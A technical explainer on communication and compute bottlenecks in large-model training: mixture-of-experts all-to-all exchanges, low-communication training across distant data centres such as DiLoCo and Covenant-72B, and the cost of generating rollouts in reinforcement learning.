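With the standard software, the time on H100s increases by a factor of 4.6 when the experts no longer fit in one server. On GB200s it barely changes, because even 64 chips fit in one rack. The H100 time for 64 chips is close to the formula's prediction. If each token goes to eight experts at 16 bits per number, each chip must send 411 MB out of the server, which takes 8.2 ms over a 50 GB/s link.

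Before optimization, all-to-all exchanges take 40–60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time when the experts are spread over H100 servers, and about 20% within a GB200 rack, according to the same report. NVIDIA sells the racks, so it has an interest in this comparison, but both shares fit its more detailed measurements. On H100s, the standard exchanges for all 58 layers take 0.51 ms of chip time per token, assuming that they take as long in the backward pass as in the forward pass. NVIDIA's tuned H100 cluster, which hid nearly all communication, needed 0.71 ms per token for everything else. If the exchanges didn't overlap with this other work, they would take 42% of the total time. The same calculation for the rack gives 19%.

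The comparison is still flattering to the racks, because it describes H100 clusters before anyone has tried to hide the exchange.

Factors other than the network also reduce the share of time that mixture-of-experts models spend on useful arithmetic. NVIDIA's measurements show that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time in Llama 3 405B, a dense model, and under 50% in DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Choosing experts and sorting tokens take about 9% of a layer's time even after optimization. The chip also runs many more small operations, and it may sit idle between them while the CPU prepares the next one.

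### How DeepSeek-V3 hides the exchange

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower scale-up links. The 64 chips that share a layer's experts sit in eight servers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so if the two did not overlap, the chips would spend roughly half their time waiting.

Communication is hard to overlap with computation because the experts can't start before their tokens arrive, and the next layer can't start before the results return. DeepSeek's engineers therefore used a schedule they call DualPipe, in which each chip works on two micro-batches at once, one in its forward pass and one in its backward pass. While tokens from one are travelling, the chip computes for the other.

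To fill the idle gaps more exactly, each chip splits the backward pass in two. It computes the gradient with respect to a layer's inputs immediately and leaves the gradient with respect to the weights until it would otherwise be idle. Micro-batches enter the pipeline from both ends, which also shortens the idle time at the start and finish, but each chip has to hold two copies of its share of the parameters. The second copy takes little extra memory when 64 chips share the experts.

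DeepSeek also reduced the traffic between servers. The router may pick experts on at most four servers, and a token is sent to each of them only once. It goes over the scale-out network to one chip on each server, which forwards it over the scale-up network to the chips with the chosen experts. If a token's eight experts were spread evenly over eight servers, seven copies would normally leave its server, but these rules reduce that to about three and a half. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers halves the dispatch traffic again.

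The DeepSeek-V3 report describes the all-to-all exchange as fully hidden behind computation. NVIDIA tested a similar schedule on H100s. With faster exchange software but no overlap, the exchange took 30–40% of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Overlap reduced the exposed part to less than 5%.

Communication slows arithmetic even when the two overlap. In DeepSeek's design, 20 of the chip's 132 processing units only send and receive data. NVIDIA found that setting them aside made matrix multiplication about 20% less efficient. If multiplication takes half of the step, that lengthens the step by about an eighth. This is far less than the time saved by overlapping, but it doesn't appear in a profile that shows only the communication that isn't overlapped.

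Tao and colleagues tried two overlap schemes on newer chips and adopted neither, partly because overlapping the operations could slow them down by more than the time it saved. Their servers had very fast internal links, so there was less waiting time for overlap to hide.

Overlap has also worked on Huawei's Ascend chips. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models of up to 1.1 trillion parameters that China Telecom and Huawei trained on these chips. Replacing the single all-to-all with separate exchanges between and within servers raised throughput by about 15% when 16 chips shared the experts. Overlap then reduced expert communication from 30% to 5%, though the report is unclear about whether these are shares of training time or of total communication time.

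### How MegaScale-MoE shrinks it

ByteDance's engineers kept each layer's experts inside one server and used pipeline parallelism to divide the layers among servers. *MegaScale-MoE* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that communication had taken 43.6% of the forward pass and 32% of the whole training time for one of the company's models on H100-generation chips.

Much of that came from tensor parallelism, which splits every expert across n chips, so every chip needs data from every token. Expert parallelism sends each token only to its K experts, which reduces the traffic to K/n of that amount. ByteDance's 352-billion-parameter model uses three experts per token and eight chips per server, so its expert traffic falls to three eighths. Expert parallelism also keeps each expert whole, and larger matrices run more efficiently.

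This advantage disappears if K is close to n or larger, and an all-to-all is in any case slower per byte than a ring exchange. In that case, the system sends all tokens to all chips in the server, and each chip discards the tokens it doesn't need. In tests on one model, this was faster when each token went to more than six experts.

For attention, Jin and colleagues split each text's tokens across chips instead of the weights. By their formula, this cuts the data exchanged for the 352-billion-parameter model to 31% of the amount under tensor parallelism. Every chip must then store all the attention weights, but these are a small part of the total in a mixture-of-experts model.

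Where computation still has to wait for data from other chips, chips start on the first pieces before the rest arrive, as in Meta's NCCLX. This shortened training steps by 7–13%. The engineers also halved gradient traffic by sending gradients as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Summing them from chip to chip around a ring would accumulate rounding errors, so each chip receives the separate gradients and sums them at 32 bits. DeepSeek later did the same for V4's experts.

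On 240 to 1,440 H800s, MegaScale-MoE trained the 352-billion-parameter model 1.65 to 1.88 times as fast as Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software. Eliminating communication that took 32% of the training time would make training at most 1.47 times as fast, so the rest of the speedup probably came from more efficient arithmetic, unless communication took more than 32% of the baseline's time. The baseline was also fairly weak, because it used a version of Megatron-LM that was several months old and applied tensor parallelism to the experts, which NVIDIA now advises against in its report.

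MFU fell from 32% on 240 chips to 28% on 1,440. Jin and colleagues attribute the decline to the fixed batch size, which left fewer micro-batches for each pipeline. When the batch size grew with the cluster, throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of chips.

### The argument that networks are fast enough

NVIDIA's report describes mixture-of-experts training as fundamentally communication-bound unless engineers divide the work with sparsity in mind. *DeepSeek-V4*, however, reports that communication within one expert layer takes less time in total than computation, so a chip can do all of the communication while it computes. DeepSeek's engineers divide the experts into small groups, called waves. The chip computes one wave while receiving the tokens for the next and sending back the results of the last.

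They also calculated how much bandwidth this requires. An expert consists of three matrices, each connecting the model's width h with the expert's own width d. Sending one token through it takes 2hd operations per matrix, or 6hd in total. The token travels to the expert as h numbers of 8 bits and returns as h numbers of 16 bits, which makes 3h bytes:

$$\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 2 \times 3{,}072 = 6{,}144$$

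A chip can therefore complete the exchange without delaying its computation if it does no more than 6,144 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. DeepSeek's engineers expect "diminishing returns" from bandwidth beyond that point, and they advise chip makers to balance bandwidth with computing speed instead of raising it without limit.

The derivation is correct for the forward pass. The model's width, the number of experts and the number chosen per token cancel out, so only the expert's width, d, and the number formats matter. Jin and colleagues had derived the same rule for 16-bit numbers in both directions, which gives a threshold of 1.5d. Their experts are 14,336 numbers wide, so the threshold is about 21,500 FLOP per byte, which even an H100's scale-out link would meet. DeepSeek's experts are much narrower, and the smaller V4-Flash, with d = 2,048, has a threshold of only 4,096.

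The next table compares V4-Pro's threshold with actual chips at their peak speeds. A ratio above 1 means the exchange takes longer than the experts' arithmetic.

| Link | FLOP per byte, 16-bit | Exchange ÷ arithmetic | FLOP per byte, 8-bit | Exchange ÷ arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, within a server | 2,200 | 0.36 | 4,400 | 0.72 |
| H100, between servers | 19,800 | 3.2 | 39,600 | 6.4 |
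| Blackwell, within a rack | 2,800 | 0.45 | 5,600 | 0.90 |
| Rubin, within a rack | 2,700 | 0.43 | 11,700 | 1.9 |
| Rubin, between racks | 17,800 | 2.9 | 77,800 | 13 |

The claim holds on scale-up networks for every chip at 16 bits and for all but Rubin at 8 bits. It fails by a wide margin between servers or racks. Sending each token only once per server helps, but not enough. This would lower the 3.2 to about 2.1 if a token's six experts were spread at random over eight H100 servers.

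Real chips run well below their peak speed, though, so computation takes longer and leaves more time for the exchange. NVIDIA's measurements for DeepSeek-V3 allow a more realistic comparison. For 4,096 tokens, the chosen experts in one layer take 2.9 trillion operations in the forward pass. The table estimates their computation time from the average speed NVIDIA reached over the whole training step, and its communication time includes both exchanges, using HybridEP.

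| | Speed per chip | Expert arithmetic | Dispatch and combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 64 chips in eight servers | 368 TFLOP/s | 7.8 ms | 9.0 ms |
| GB200s, 64 chips in one rack | 1,048 TFLOP/s | 2.8 ms | 1.4 ms |

Within the rack, the exchange takes half as long as the arithmetic, so DeepSeek's claim holds comfortably. Between H100 servers, the two take nearly the same time, in line with the 1:1 ratio that DeepSeek reported for V3. The backward pass doubles the arithmetic while the exchange stays about the same, and attention provides more computation to overlap with the exchange. Computation can therefore hide the exchange almost completely even between servers, as NVIDIA's result of under 5% shows. This requires a schedule like DualPipe, which overlaps the exchange with work from other layers and micro-batches, because the experts' own arithmetic is not enough.

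Rubin's ratio of 1.9 at 8 bits would likewise be a problem only if the experts ran at more than about half of peak speed. NVIDIA's GB200s averaged 21% of their 8-bit peak.

The rule also assumes that tokens are spread evenly and leaves out latency. If one expert receives far more tokens than the others, its chip takes longer to receive and process them, and the other chips have to wait. With small batches, the fixed delay of each message matters more than bandwidth. DeepSeek reports that its waves made processing 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without them, but these tests covered running finished models, not training.

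### What the racks change

The NVIDIA and DeepSeek reports conflict less than they seem to, because communication can take 20% of training time before overlap and still take less time than computation. The value of a faster network to a buyer depends on how much time it still saves after engineers have overlapped as much communication with computation as they can.

In NVIDIA's tuned runs of DeepSeek-V3, GB200s were 2.8 times as fast per chip as H100s, though the GB200 test used 256 chips and the H100 test 1,024, which probably favoured the GB200s slightly. The GB200's rated arithmetic speed is about 2.5 times the H100's, so everything else, including the rack's network and the larger memory, added only about 13%. The rack also makes training simpler, because NVIDIA's engineers did not need to overlap communication with computation on GB200s, which would have used extra memory and occupied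 some of the chips' processing units.

Once the exchange was no longer the main bottleneck on GB200s, the CPUs were, because they could not issue small operations fast enough. NVIDIA reduced the delay by recording sequences of operations once and replaying them. Its benchmarks forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, so they exclude any time that real training loses to imbalance.

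Large mixture-of-experts models can also train well without rack-scale systems. Tao and colleagues reached 858 TFLOP/s per chip with a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on ordinary eight-chip servers of B300s, a later Blackwell chip. NVIDIA reports 1,233 TFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3 on rack-scale systems with the same kind of chip. The models differ, and Tao and colleagues had to recompute every layer's intermediate results to save memory. In a separate test, this recomputation reduced throughput by about a fifth, which alone could account for more than half of the gap.

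## Training across distant data centres, 2023–2026

Fast racks and networks only help if all the chips are in one place, and the electricity supply may not allow that. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* projects that the largest training clusters will need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than any US power plant can produce. Grid operators take over 55 months to process a request for more than 200 megawatts. Many gas plants run only at peak demand and have spare capacity, but the largest surplus Epoch AI found at one US plant was about 800 megawatts. A developer could therefore get power sooner by spreading a run over many smaller sites. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) also mentions building permits and data that must legally stay where they are as reasons to spread out training.

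Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in optical fibre, so a message takes about 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 km, compared with tens of microseconds across Meta's cluster. The chips at a site also share the link to another site. If 10,000 H100s shared a link of 1,000 Gbit/s, each would have a four-thousandth of its usual scale-out bandwidth. Tensor and expert parallelism need exchanges inside every layer, which would be far too slow at these distances. Each site therefore usually holds a complete copy of the model, and the sites exchange only gradients or weights.

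### Training apart and averaging the changes

Compressing the gradient still leaves an exchange, with its delay, in every step. *DiLoCo* (2023) describes a method that exchanges data only once in many steps. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, works as follows:

1. All M sites start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on different data, using an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW. It doesn't contact the other sites.
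3. Each site subtracts its new weights, θₘ, from the old ones to find how far they have moved.
4. The sites average these differences in an all-reduce.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and updates the shared weights. All sites continue from the result.

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta - \theta_m\right), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \text{OuterOpt}(\theta, \Delta)$$

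If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ, the new weights would be the average of the sites' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward and produces a much better model than plain averaging. The method is the same as ordinary data parallelism when H = 1 and the inner optimizer is the simplest one. With a larger H, the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs and may be worse.

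Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters. Each step takes 10 seconds of arithmetic, and the link between the sites carries 100 Gbit/s in each direction. If the sites exchange one 2-byte number per parameter, each exchange sends 200 GB each way and takes 16 seconds.

| Method | Sent by each site in 100 steps | Time on the link |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 20 TB | 1,600 seconds |
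| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 200 GB | 16 seconds |
| DiLoCo, H = 100, 4-bit numbers | 50 GB | 4 seconds |

With data parallelism, about 6.7 of the 16 seconds of communication in each step can overlap with the backward pass, so the chips would compute for 52% of the time. With DiLoCo, they would compute for 98% of the time even without any overlap.

### Spreading out the exchange

DiLoCo saves less bandwidth than the factor of H suggests when chips must stay busy nearly all the time. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated a model of Llama 3 405B's size. To keep chips computing 95% of the time, data parallelism needed 324 Gbit/s between sites, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 34 Gbit/s, about a tenth as much. Data parallelism overlaps most of its communication with the backward pass, whereas in the original DiLoCo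 every site stops until the exchange finishes. DeepSeek-V3, which has far more weights relative to its computation, needed 72 Gbit/s with the same H.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes:

- Sites exchange one fragment of the model at a time. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, they could exchange one at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250.
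- Sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the shared version arrives a few steps later, each site blends it with its own newer one.
- Sites send the changes as 4-bit numbers but add them up at 32 bits.

In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, this kept chips computing 95% of the time with 1–5 Gbit/s, compared with 100–300 Gbit/s for data parallelism. The figure is plausible for the largest model, which has 50 GB of 4-bit changes to send over 100 steps. That is 0.5 GB per step, which takes 0.8 seconds at 5 Gbit/s. Larger models need no more bandwidth than small ones as long as each step also takes longer.

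The shared version of a fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting each site start the next round from its own latest weights while the sites average in the background, so the copies never fully agree. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, the chips spent much more of their time computing than with the original DiLoCo, but some versions of the method learned a little more slowly.

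### Letting sites run at their own pace

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, published by Google researchers in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each site trains continuously, while a separate program on ordinary processors collects and merges one of the model's 24 fragments at each step, so each fragment is merged once every 24 steps. The program can proceed with data from only one site. It gives more influence to sites that have processed more tokens, and a site that has been offline for a long time copies its weights from a working one.

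Merging too early harms the model. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, merging as soon as one site reported lowered the average score on image tasks from 37.6 to 25.7. When the program used spare time to wait briefly for more sites, the score was 37.0 and no chip was idle. Waiting for all eight sites every time would have wasted 16% of the chips' time.

The next table gives the simulated bandwidth, in Gbit/s, that a 5-billion-parameter model needs for chips to compute 50% or 95% of the time.

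| Sites and arithmetic per step | Data parallelism, 50% | 95% | Decoupled, 16-bit, 50% | 95% | Decoupled, 4-bit, 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sites, 1 second | 49 | 113 | 0.58 | 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 2 sites, 5 seconds | 9.5 | 23 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 8 sites, 1 second | 85 | 198 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 8 sites, 5 seconds | 17 | 40 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Eight sites need about 1.75 times as much bandwidth as two, which matches the formula for a ring. The data-parallel figures are also easy to reproduce. With one second of arithmetic and one second of waiting, the 80 Gbit gradient can be sent during the wait and during two thirds of a second of the backward pass, which requires 48 Gbit/s.

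The bandwidth figures for Decoupled DiLoCo look too low. Sending a twenty-fourth of the model at 16 bits means sending 3.3 Gbit per step, which would require about 3.2 Gbit/s at 95%, not 1.9. The simulation may have let two fragments travel at once, each using the link's full bandwidth. Even at 3.2 Gbit/s, the method needs only about a thirty-fifth of the bandwidth of data parallelism, or less than a hundredth with 4-bit numbers.

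*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) supports the main result with a real test, in which a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on eight groups of chips in four US regions, over links of 2–5 Gbit/s. Training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one data centre, and more than 20 times as fast as data parallelism over the same links. The paper calls the second comparison somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large data-parallel run would reserve more bandwidth.

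### What the model loses

Charles and colleagues measured how much DiLoCo harms the model by comparing the final loss with that of data parallelism on the same data. They trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, using H = 30 and 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
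| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty grows with the number of sites and mostly shrinks as models get larger, although with four sites it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. Even a small increase in loss can take a lot of computation to make up. In the study's fit for data parallelism, loss is inversely proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.095, and computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Making up for a 1.1% higher loss would therefore take about 26% more computation, and making up for 0.3% about 6% more. Making up the penalty for the smallest model on eight sites would take more than twice the computation.

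The comparison also makes DiLoCo look slightly better than it is. Adding the outer optimizer to single-site training lowered the loss by 0.2% at 10 billion parameters, so part of the benefit comes from the optimizer and doesn't depend on using distant sites. Compared with that stronger baseline, training a model of this size across two sites needs no extra computation, and training it across four needs about 11% more.

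Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the same study that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. A naive extrapolation implies that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a central run. That number is very uncertain because the study tested no more than eight sites and the estimate doesn't account for the penalty shrinking in larger models.

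Less frequent exchanges also raise the loss, though less so in larger models. But DiLoCo's best batch size is larger than data parallelism's, and it grows with the number of sites. Larger batches let training use more chips at once and finish in fewer steps, which helps when the critical batch size limits the size of a cluster.

Decoupled DiLoCo did about as well as data parallelism in its longest test of a 5-billion-parameter model, which used a trillion tokens and eight groups of chips. It averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism, and 58.8 on image tasks, compared with 58.7. In shorter runs of models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, text scores were similar, but image scores were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower. Going from 8 to 16 groups lowered the 2-billion-parameter model's image score from 37.6 to 33.6. The penalty therefore seems small for a few sites and long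 runs, but these tests are too small to rule out a loss equivalent to a few per cent of a frontier model's training computation.

### Covenant-72B

The largest test of infrequent exchange over the ordinary internet was the training of a 72-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips. Anyone with the hardware could join. Software tested whether each contribution improved the model before accepting it, and paid the contributors through a blockchain.

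Every 30 steps, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, as 2-bit numbers, and kept the rest for later rounds. This made an update 146 times smaller than if every change had been sent at 32 bits. A round consisted of 20 minutes of computation and on average 70 seconds of everything else, so participants spent 94.5% of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters, a round had about 38 minutes of computation and 8.3 minutes of everything else, so computation took 82% of the time.

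The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the stated limits of 110 Mbit/s for sending and 500 Mbit/s for receiving. A compressed update is about 2 GB, so sending one would take 143 seconds and receiving 19 others would take 10 minutes. The limits may apply to each of a participant's eight chips, which would cut the download to about 75 seconds. If they applied to the whole participant, computing would take up less than two thirds of the time.

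The chips ran far below their maximum speed, despite the 94.5% figure. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens in 20 minutes, which works out to about 530 TFLOP/s per chip. That is an MFU of about 21%, roughly half of Llama 3's, and slow communication explains little of the gap.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained on a single cluster, scored 65.5%, and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below K2's 82.9% and Llama 2 70B's 84.3%. These scores show that the method can produce a competent large model. Because the three models used different training data, the scores don't show how much better Covenant-72B would have been with an exchange at every step.

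The run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 that the computation used in training runs over the internet had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but thinks internet runs are unlikely to catch up this decade. The main obstacle is gathering enough chips, since many ways to save bandwidth are still untried.

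### Keeping every step synchronized

A company that owns its data centres can also lay enough fibre to keep using ordinary data parallelism. Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI worked out what a much larger version would require if it were spread across 23 sites near existing gas plants in the eastern United States.

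| Part of the design | Value |
|---|---|
| Total power | 10 GW |
| Chips | about 3.7 million, in 51,000 GB200 racks |
| Fibre ring | 4,800 km |
| Bandwidth between neighbouring sites | 6 million Gbit/s each way |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion used per token |
| Training | 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days, 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Batch | 1.1 billion tokens |

Each step would take about 4.8 seconds. Sending the gradient at 16 bits per number would take about 190 milliseconds, and the signal would take another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. Even if none of this exchange overlapped with computation, it would lengthen training by less than 5%. The travel delay matters little because it occurs only once per step, whereas the latency limit on very large runs comes from delays in every layer.

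Fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. The bandwidth is 30 times that of a large transatlantic cable, but each chip's share is less than a tenth of the speed of its own network port.

The result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from Bergsma and colleagues' tests. For the same amount of data, the critical-batch law with an exponent of 0.47 gives a batch of only about 280 to 360 million tokens. At 280 million, a step would last 1.2 seconds, and the exchange would add 18% if it didn't overlap with computation. But the backward pass would take about 0.8 seconds, so good software could still hide most of the exchange behind it. A more serious weakness is that the calculation assumes efficient training within each site, with an MFU of 30%.

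Another way to stay close to synchronous training is to add up the updates inside the network. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* proposes using programmable chips along the route to copy and sum the updates, much as SwitchML does within a rack.

Long-distance fibre can also carry DiLoCo's updates more efficiently. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning What Multi Datacenter Training Needs*, simulated DiLoCo on four sites connected by long-distance fibre. Over 1,000 km, sending 5 bits per number instead of 16 tripled the rate at which one wavelength of light could carry updates, to 158 billion numbers per second. At that rate, sending a full update for a 100-billion-parameter model takes 0.6 seconds. Operators usually design links to work 99.999% of the time, but training tolerated losing 2% of the rounds. Relaxing the design to match increased the rate by only another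 6%.

The figure of 5 bits comes from a network with 22,000 parameters. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated 1 bit early in training. But in tests of Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 bits raised a 2-billion-parameter model's loss by 32%, while 4 bits raised it by only 0.09%. Four or five bits is therefore a sensible estimate for now.

### Which method suits which run

For a company building data centres worth billions of dollars, saving bandwidth is a poor reason to synchronize less often than every step. In Epoch AI's design, if less frequent synchronization meant that a model needed just 1% more computation, the extra chips and buildings would cost about $2.4 billion, nearly six times the price of the network. Synchronous training is the better choice for a few large sites with dedicated fibre, though NVIDIA's test with two sites was far smaller than a run across 23 would be.

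Hardware failures are a stronger argument for DiLoCo at that scale. If chips failed as often as in Llama 3's training, a cluster of 3.7 million would have a failure about every 50 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* includes a simulation of 600,000 chips that each fail once a year, so failures are nearly as frequent. The chips spent 69% of their time on useful work with data parallelism that could continue on fewer chips after a failure, and 94% with Decoupled DiLoCo in eight groups. That difference would outweigh even a 26% penalty in computation. However, nobody has published a test of the method on a frontier-sized model, and the simulated data-parallel system may recover more slowly than the best real ones.

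Where sites have only a few Gbit/s between them, synchronous training of a large model is impractical and DiLoCo is clearly the better choice. The evidence for DiLoCo is good for two to eight sites and models of up to about 12 billion parameters. Covenant-72B extends it to about 20 participants and 72 billion parameters, but has no controlled measure of how much quality the model lost.

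## Reinforcement learning and the cost of generating text, 2024–2026

Pretraining uses text that exists before the run starts, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text. It has to keep generating more because every update changes the model. Developers began doing this on a large scale in 2024 to train models that reason at length before they answer. The forward and backward passes and the exchanges between chips work as they do in pretraining, but much of the time now goes to generating text one token at a time.

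### The four parts of a step

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of 86 works, divide a step into four phases:

1. The model generates several answers, called rollouts, to each question in a batch.
2. A program or another model scores them, for example by checking the final result or running code against tests.
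3. The chips run forward and backward passes over the rollouts and update the weights.
4. The new weights go to the chips that generate text.

A common method, GRPO, compares each rollout's score r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores for the same question:

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the other six score 0, each right answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, although the group took as much computation to generate as any other. This happens in 43% of groups of eight when the model gets a question right nine times out of ten.

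### Why generation leaves the arithmetic units idle

A chip can process all the tokens of a text together when training on it, but has to generate them one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A response of 16,000 tokens therefore takes 16,000 forward passes in a row. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this dependence as the main bottleneck and notes that the scoring phase does not have it.

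Each of those passes reads all the weights from memory. For a model with N parameters, that is 2N bytes at 16 bits each, and the arithmetic for one token is 2N FLOP. If the chip generates b responses side by side, it can use each weight b times per read:

$$\frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{bytes}} = \frac{2Nb}{2N} = b$$

An H100 can do about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs about 295 responses in progress to keep its arithmetic units busy. Mixture-of-experts models need far more. In DeepSeek-V3, each expert receives about one token in 32, so about 9,400 responses would have to be in progress for each expert to receive 295 tokens on average.

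One H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights in a model with 8 billion parameters. Generating a single response requires one such read per token, so a response of 16,000 tokens takes at least 76 seconds. Training on that response takes about 2 seconds at 400 TFLOP/s. If 295 responses could share each read, they would all be ready in the same 76 seconds, and training on them would take over nine minutes. Generation needs only a third as much arithmetic as training, so it is slow because too few responses share each read.

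Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in *TAILROLL*. Each response advanced half as fast when the chips generated 256 at once as when they generated only one, so the chips produced about 128 times as many tokens per second in total.

Long responses make it hard to run that many at once. For attention, the model stores two lists of numbers per layer for every earlier token, and the chip reads all of them to produce each new token. In a model built like Llama 3.1 8B, these lists take up 131 KB per token, or 2.1 GB for a response of 16,000 tokens. An 80 GB chip has room for the weights and about 30 such responses. To produce one more token for each response, the chip reads 79 GB, which takes 24 milliseconds. Not counting the arithmetic for attention, it runs at about 2% of its peak arithmetic speed during that time.

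Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated the effect of batch size for a 110-billion-parameter model with prompts of 8,000 tokens and responses of 32,000. Generating 32 responses at once instead of 1 made each pass 2.3 times as long, so throughput rose by a factor of 13.8. By the same calculation, each response's state is about 4% of the size of the weights, so even an unlimited batch would raise throughput at most about 23-fold, and the chip would never come close to 295 FLOP per byte.

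### How much of a step goes to rollouts

The survey cites earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, over 90% of step time. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports up to 70%, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. Rollouts took a smaller share in Gholipour and colleagues' own runs. All the runs in the table are synchronous, so training waits for every rollout to finish.

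| Model and chips | Responses | Rollout share of step time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 16 Ascend 910Bs | as long as those of a production service | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B, 16 Ascend 910Bs | lengthened to imitate long reasoning | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B, Ascend 910Cs | mostly short, median 77 tokens | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B, Ascend 910Cs | same workload | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B, Ascend 910Cs | competition mathematics, median 5,434 tokens, limit 8,192 | 66% |
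| Qwen3-14B, Ascend 910Cs | mixed tasks, median 366 tokens | 76% |

The production-service runs replay traffic recorded in 2024, before long reasoning was common, so they probably understate the share for current reasoning models.

Gholipour and colleagues conclude that the rollout share grows with response length, but their last two rows don't fit that conclusion well. The mixed tasks have a far shorter median response than the mathematics problems but a higher rollout share. Longer responses also take longer to train on, which limits how far they can raise the share. The mixed tasks have a much longer tail, and the longest 1% of their responses are at least 17 times the median length. One very long response delays the whole step while adding little to the training work.

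The share of each training step spent generating rollouts limits how much time faster generation can save. Doubling generation speed shortens the step by about 25% if rollouts take 49% of the time, and by 45% if they take 90%.

### Waiting for the longest rollout, and for tools

In one step of the workload with mostly short responses, the typical request took about 5 seconds and the longest took 94. Four copies of the model shared the work, and those that finished early were idle until the longest response was complete. Across the Qwen3-14B workloads, the chips that generate text were idle for 17–33% of the rollout phase. In one run with the 32-billion-parameter model, they were idle for 57% of it.

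Better assignment of the work barely helps. A rollout phase can't be shorter than the average work per copy or than the longest single response:

$$T_{\text{rollout}} \geq \max\left(\text{average work per copy},\ \text{longest response}\right)$$

In every workload, the longest response set the minimum time for the generation phase, and the typical step came within about 1% of that minimum. Even a scheduler that knew all the response lengths in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary scheduler's time. Shortening the phase therefore requires generating the longest response faster or stopping it before it finishes.

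The long tail also makes the memory problem worse. *EfficientRollout* (2026) points out that fewer responses remain in progress as the short ones finish. By the end of the phase, the chip may be reading all its weights to produce only a few tokens.

When a model learns to act as an agent, a rollout also includes waiting for tools, such as a test suite or a simulated computer. Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) warn in *ReFlow* that tool time can be the largest part of a request, though they don't measure its share. Faster memory doesn't shorten this wait. The chips can work on other rollouts in the meantime, but the waiting rollout's stored state takes up memory. For Qwen3-32B, the state for 100,000 tokens of text and tool output takes up 26 GB. If the chip discards that state, or the next turn goes to another chip, the model has to process the whole text again.

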